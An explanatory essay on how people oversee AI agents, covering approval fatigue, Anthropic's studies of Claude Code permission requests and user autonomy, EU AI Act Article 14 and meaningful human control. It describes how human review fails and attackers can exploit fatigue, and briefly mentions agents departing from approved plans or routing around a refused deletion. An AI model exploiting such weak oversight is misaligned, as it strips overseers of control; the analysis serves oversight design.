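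Attention is the hardest of the five to keep up. Someone who has approved 100 harmless requests has learned that reading them rarely reveals a problem, and an employer who measures only speed gives them another reason not to read carefully.

### Approving, monitoring and answering questions

Most oversight of a running agent takes one of three forms, which users can combine.

| Form | Main strength | Main weakness |
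|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action | Nothing happens before someone has had a chance to refuse | People stop reading the requests |
| A person monitors and can interrupt | Takes less effort, and the person can judge a series of actions together | Harm may happen before anyone notices |
| The system asks when it is unsure | Directs attention to difficult choices | The system doesn't ask about mistakes it can't recognise |

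People quickly tire of approving each action in advance, a problem researchers call approval fatigue, although this looks like the strictest of these forms of oversight. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity have both identified approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, and researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to cause it deliberately.

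Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of the problem. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, hired 1,053 paid testers who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission request to show a clearly dangerous command, though approving it never ran anything harmful. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

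The testers worked in a practice environment with none of their own code at risk, which may have made them careless. They also knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. The figures appeared in an announcement that an automatic checker would replace most permission requests, so the company had an interest in showing that human review works badly. But even a catch rate several times higher would leave a serious gap in oversight.

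Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if only one in 1,000 were harmful. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work. A plan gives them more to disagree about, and some rejections must be matters of taste, but users evidently read the plans. However, the agent may depart from a plan after users approve it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

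People don't automatically review approval requests more carefully when they get fewer of them. Yan had 113 people without a professional software background supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. One group approved every action, a second had an AI model review the actions, and a third wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

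The third group's rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked about 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with about 60% in the first group, which had to review every action. People in the third group had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed most of the decisions. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. Eighteen requests may be too few to cause much fatigue, so the experiment doesn't show how well the first group would have done after 200 requests.

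### Anthropic's study of its users

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the most detailed public account of how people oversee agents in real work. It draws on two sources. Records from Claude Code show whole sessions, including when users approved actions automatically or interrupted the agent. The second source is a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message) from the company's public interface. This sample covers thousands of other customers' products, but shows only one action at a time.

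For privacy reasons, the researchers had Claude, the company's AI model, classify the underlying conversations rather than read them themselves. Claude estimated how risky an action was and whether a person was involved.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval, users with fewer than 50 sessions | About 20% |
| The same, users with about 750 sessions | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted, users with about 10 sessions | 5% |
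| The same, more experienced users | About 9% |
| Tool calls that appeared to have a human in the loop | 73% |
| Tool calls that appeared irreversible | 0.8% |

A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest one in 1,000 turns grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

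Anthropic attributes the rise in both automatic approval and interruptions to a change in how users supervise the agent as they gain experience. New users check each action beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The agent also limits itself by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Among the company's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The company concludes that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and it advises lawmakers against requiring a person to approve every action.

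Less favourably, the same numbers could mean that experienced users mostly stop checking. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses that experienced users don't intervene much more often than new ones, with a rise of only four interruptions per 100 turns. Claude Code required approval by default, so some of the increase in automatic approval may only reflect people finding the setting. The extra interruptions may come from harder tasks, as the company acknowledges. New and experienced users may also be different kinds of people, because only very heavy users could reach 750 sessions within a few months of signing up.

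Users' reasons for interrupting the agent matter more than how often they do it. In 32% of interruptions, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users stopped the agent because they had enough help to continue alone. An interruption therefore shows that someone was present, but it may have had nothing to do with preventing harm.

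The figure of 73% is probably too high, because the researchers found that Claude sometimes classified tool calls as having human involvement when they had none. Involvement also fell from 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, where mistakes are hardest to spot. Only 0.8% of actions were irreversible, but that is about 8,000 actions in the sample. Some of these may have been tests, because the researchers couldn't always tell a real action from a simulated one.

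A company that sells agents gains if lawmakers don't require constant approval, but that isn't a reason to dismiss the data, and the study discloses most of these weaknesses itself. Its main gap is that it didn't measure whether monitoring catches mistakes. The later test with planted commands showed that approval works badly, but nobody planted errors in sessions that people were only monitoring, so the result doesn't show that monitoring works better.

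Approval became rarer in later data. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests, and 62% of users had either used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about commands. In August, the automatic checker became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. The February figures therefore describe a product that now works somewhat differently.

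A second study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examined about 400,000 sessions up to April. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Users who knew the subject well gave the agent more to do per instruction. When their sessions ran into difficulty, 15% still ended in verified success, against 4% for novices. The study can't prove that expertise caused the difference, but it fits the idea that an overseer has to understand the work.

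### Does human review improve the result?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The results are in Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in units of standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

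| Comparison | Average g |
|---|---|
| The combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| The combination against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

On average, AI helped people, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. In one set of experiments, people classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone, the AI was right 73% of the time, and together they reached 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

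This is evidence against expecting a reviewer to improve the decisions of a machine that is already better at the task, and AI systems have improved greatly since 2023. But the averages combine experiments with very different results. Most of the experiments also measured ordinary accuracy, whereas a safety reviewer's job is to stop a rare disaster. A reviewer who made routine decisions slightly worse could still be worth having if they reliably caught a command that would delete a company's records.

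The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that included both people and AI models were more accurate than either alone, because the two tend to make different errors. A hospital could use this finding by recording a doctor's diagnosis before showing the AI's, because a doctor who sees the AI's answer first may repeat its mistake.

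Driving experiments show how long an inattentive person needs to take over effectively. In a 2013 simulator study by Christian Gold and colleagues, drivers who got five seconds' warning reacted sooner than those who got seven, but handled the situation less well. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton reported in 2017 that drivers who faced no emergency took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to resume control. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

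Hands on the wheel are therefore a poor sign that a driver is in control. Most of these studies used simulators, and real danger might make people more attentive, but their results are consistent with Onnasch's finding that people perform worse after a more automated system fails. A programmer who returns to an agent after an hour has the same difficulty, but usually has more time to catch up.

### Laws that rely on an overseer

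*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Green argues that people mostly can't do the job these policies give them. He also argues that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable, because when something goes wrong, an agency can blame the person who made the final decision.

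Evidence that officials sometimes override an algorithm doesn't answer this criticism, because they may override it when it is right. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before adopting one. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

Green's argument is strongest for officials who process many similar cases, such as benefit claims, where an agency could easily test whether reviewers catch errors. It doesn't show that removing the reviewer would be safer. Lawmakers have been slow to adopt Green's argument. Spatola (2026) observes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that a human in the loop is still becoming the default safeguard in American rules for AI in government.

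The EU's AI Act is more specific about what the person must be able to do. The text of European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and its context. As far as is appropriate, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

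- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar control that brings it to a safe state.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, but for some systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. There may be exceptions for police and border authorities. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

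None of this applies yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that a 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as software that ranks job applicants, until 2 December 2027. For AI in certain products already subject to EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the rules apply from 2 August 2028.

The list covers information, competence and authority well, but it is weaker on time and attention. Knowing about automation bias doesn't prevent it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that the law's focus on AI suppliers neglects two causes of the bias, the system's design and the setting in which people use it. A supplier can warn a recruiter about over-reliance, but the recruiter's employer decides whether the recruiter reviews 20 applications that day or 400. Article 14 also sets no minimum rate at which overseers must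 catch mistakes, so a company that wants to show its oversight is effective must choose its own test.

### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" came from the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments adopted it without agreeing on what it meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two conditions for such control, based on philosophers' accounts of when people are responsible for their own actions.

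The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them, so that its behaviour would change if they did. One example of failure is an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow in the background. It gave the right answers until someone showed it a husky in the snow. An air-defence system that recognises missiles only by their speed has the same flaw if a friendly aircraft can fly as fast.

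The tracing condition requires that people can trace an outcome to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who properly understood both the system and their own responsibility for it. That person need not be present when the outcome occurs. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. Similarly, responsibility for an agent's overnight mistake might trace back to the manager who gave it access to the live database. If the manager couldn't have known what the agent was able to do, responsibility might trace back to the developers.

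On this account, a person in the loop is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful human control. The F-16's collision-avoidance system can take the controls from an unconscious pilot and still be under meaningful human control, because it responds to the pilot's own reason for avoiding the ground and its engineers understood what it would do. An officer who approves a launch from an uninformative screen does little to make the weapon respond to human reasons or to ensure that anyone understands what it will do.

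Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that people can disagree about whose reasons a system should track, and that a system under meaningful human control can still serve bad ends. The tracing condition is also harder to satisfy in a large company than in theory, because hundreds of people each understood only a small part of the system. But the tracking condition suggests a practical test, in which an inspector changes a morally relevant fact, such as whether an aircraft is civilian, and checks whether the system and its crew respond differently.

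### Reviewing 200 requests or ten

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that, because a reviewer's attention is limited, a policy that sends more actions for review can be less safe than one that sends fewer.

Suppose a coding agent makes 200 requests in a day, exactly one of which is harmful, and an attentive programmer always recognises and refuses the harmful request. A programmer who reviews all 200 at three seconds each spends ten minutes and gives proper attention to only 20% of them. A programmer who spends the same ten minutes on only the ten irreversible requests has a minute for each and gives proper attention to 90% of them.

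| Policy | Chance of stopping the harmful request if it is one of the ten | Chance if it is one of the other 190 |
|---|---|---|
| Review all 200 | 20% | 20% |
| Review only the ten | 90% | 0% |

The second policy is much better only on the assumption that the harmful request is among the ten. If it isn't, nobody sees it. Let $q$ be the probability that it is. Reviewing only the ten stops the harmful request with probability $0.9q$, which is better than 20% when

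$$0.9q > 0.2, \quad \text{so} \quad q > 0.22$$

Selective review is therefore worthwhile if there is more than about a 22% chance that the dangerous request is on the short list. If the ten had been chosen at random, $q$ would be only 5%, and the programmer would do better to skim everything. The benefit depends on how well someone has identified the irreversible actions.

A harmful request among the other 190 should be reversible, but only if the labels are right and someone notices in time. Sending a file to the wrong person may look like an ordinary copy, but it can't be undone once the recipient has read the file. Several steps that each look safe can also add up to a harmful result. The programmer could reduce these risks by restricting the agent's access beforehand, reviewing the combined result at the end of the day and checking a random sample of the 190. Carefully checking 19 of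 them would give a 9% chance of catching a harmful request outside the ten, but would nearly triple the reviewing time.

The 90% attention figure is a guess, like the rest. In Yan's experiment, people who wrote rules had fewer requests to consider than people who approved every action, yet they blocked fewer of the unwanted actions. A company should therefore measure attention before relying on it.

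### Signs that oversight is nominal

An auditor can look for these signs that an overseer is having little effect:

- **Reviews take less time than reading would.** It is also suspicious if review times keep falling while the approval rate stays the same.
- **Reviewers approve planted errors.** The test with 1,053 testers showed how to do this safely, by changing what the person sees and making sure that approval runs nothing dangerous.
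- **Nobody can name a case in which the overseer improved the outcome.** A count of refusals isn't enough, because some may have been mistakes.
- **The overseer sees only the machine's recommendation.** Without independent information, such as a flight plan or the contents of a script, they can do little except agree.
- **Refusing is harder than approving.** If a refusal requires a written explanation and an approval takes one click, tired people will approve.
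- **A refusal changes only the route.** An agent that can't delete a folder with one command may try another. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that tools let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.
- **Nobody has tried the stop control under realistic conditions.** A button that works on an idle system may not stop one with 50 actions already under way.

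Planted errors give the most direct evidence, but a small test can make a reviewer seem more reliable than they are. A reviewer who catches all of 20 planted errors might still miss up to about 14% of similar ones, at 95% confidence. The errors also need to resemble real ones. They need to appear late in a shift as well as early, because the testers who had already seen 50 requests missed almost everything.
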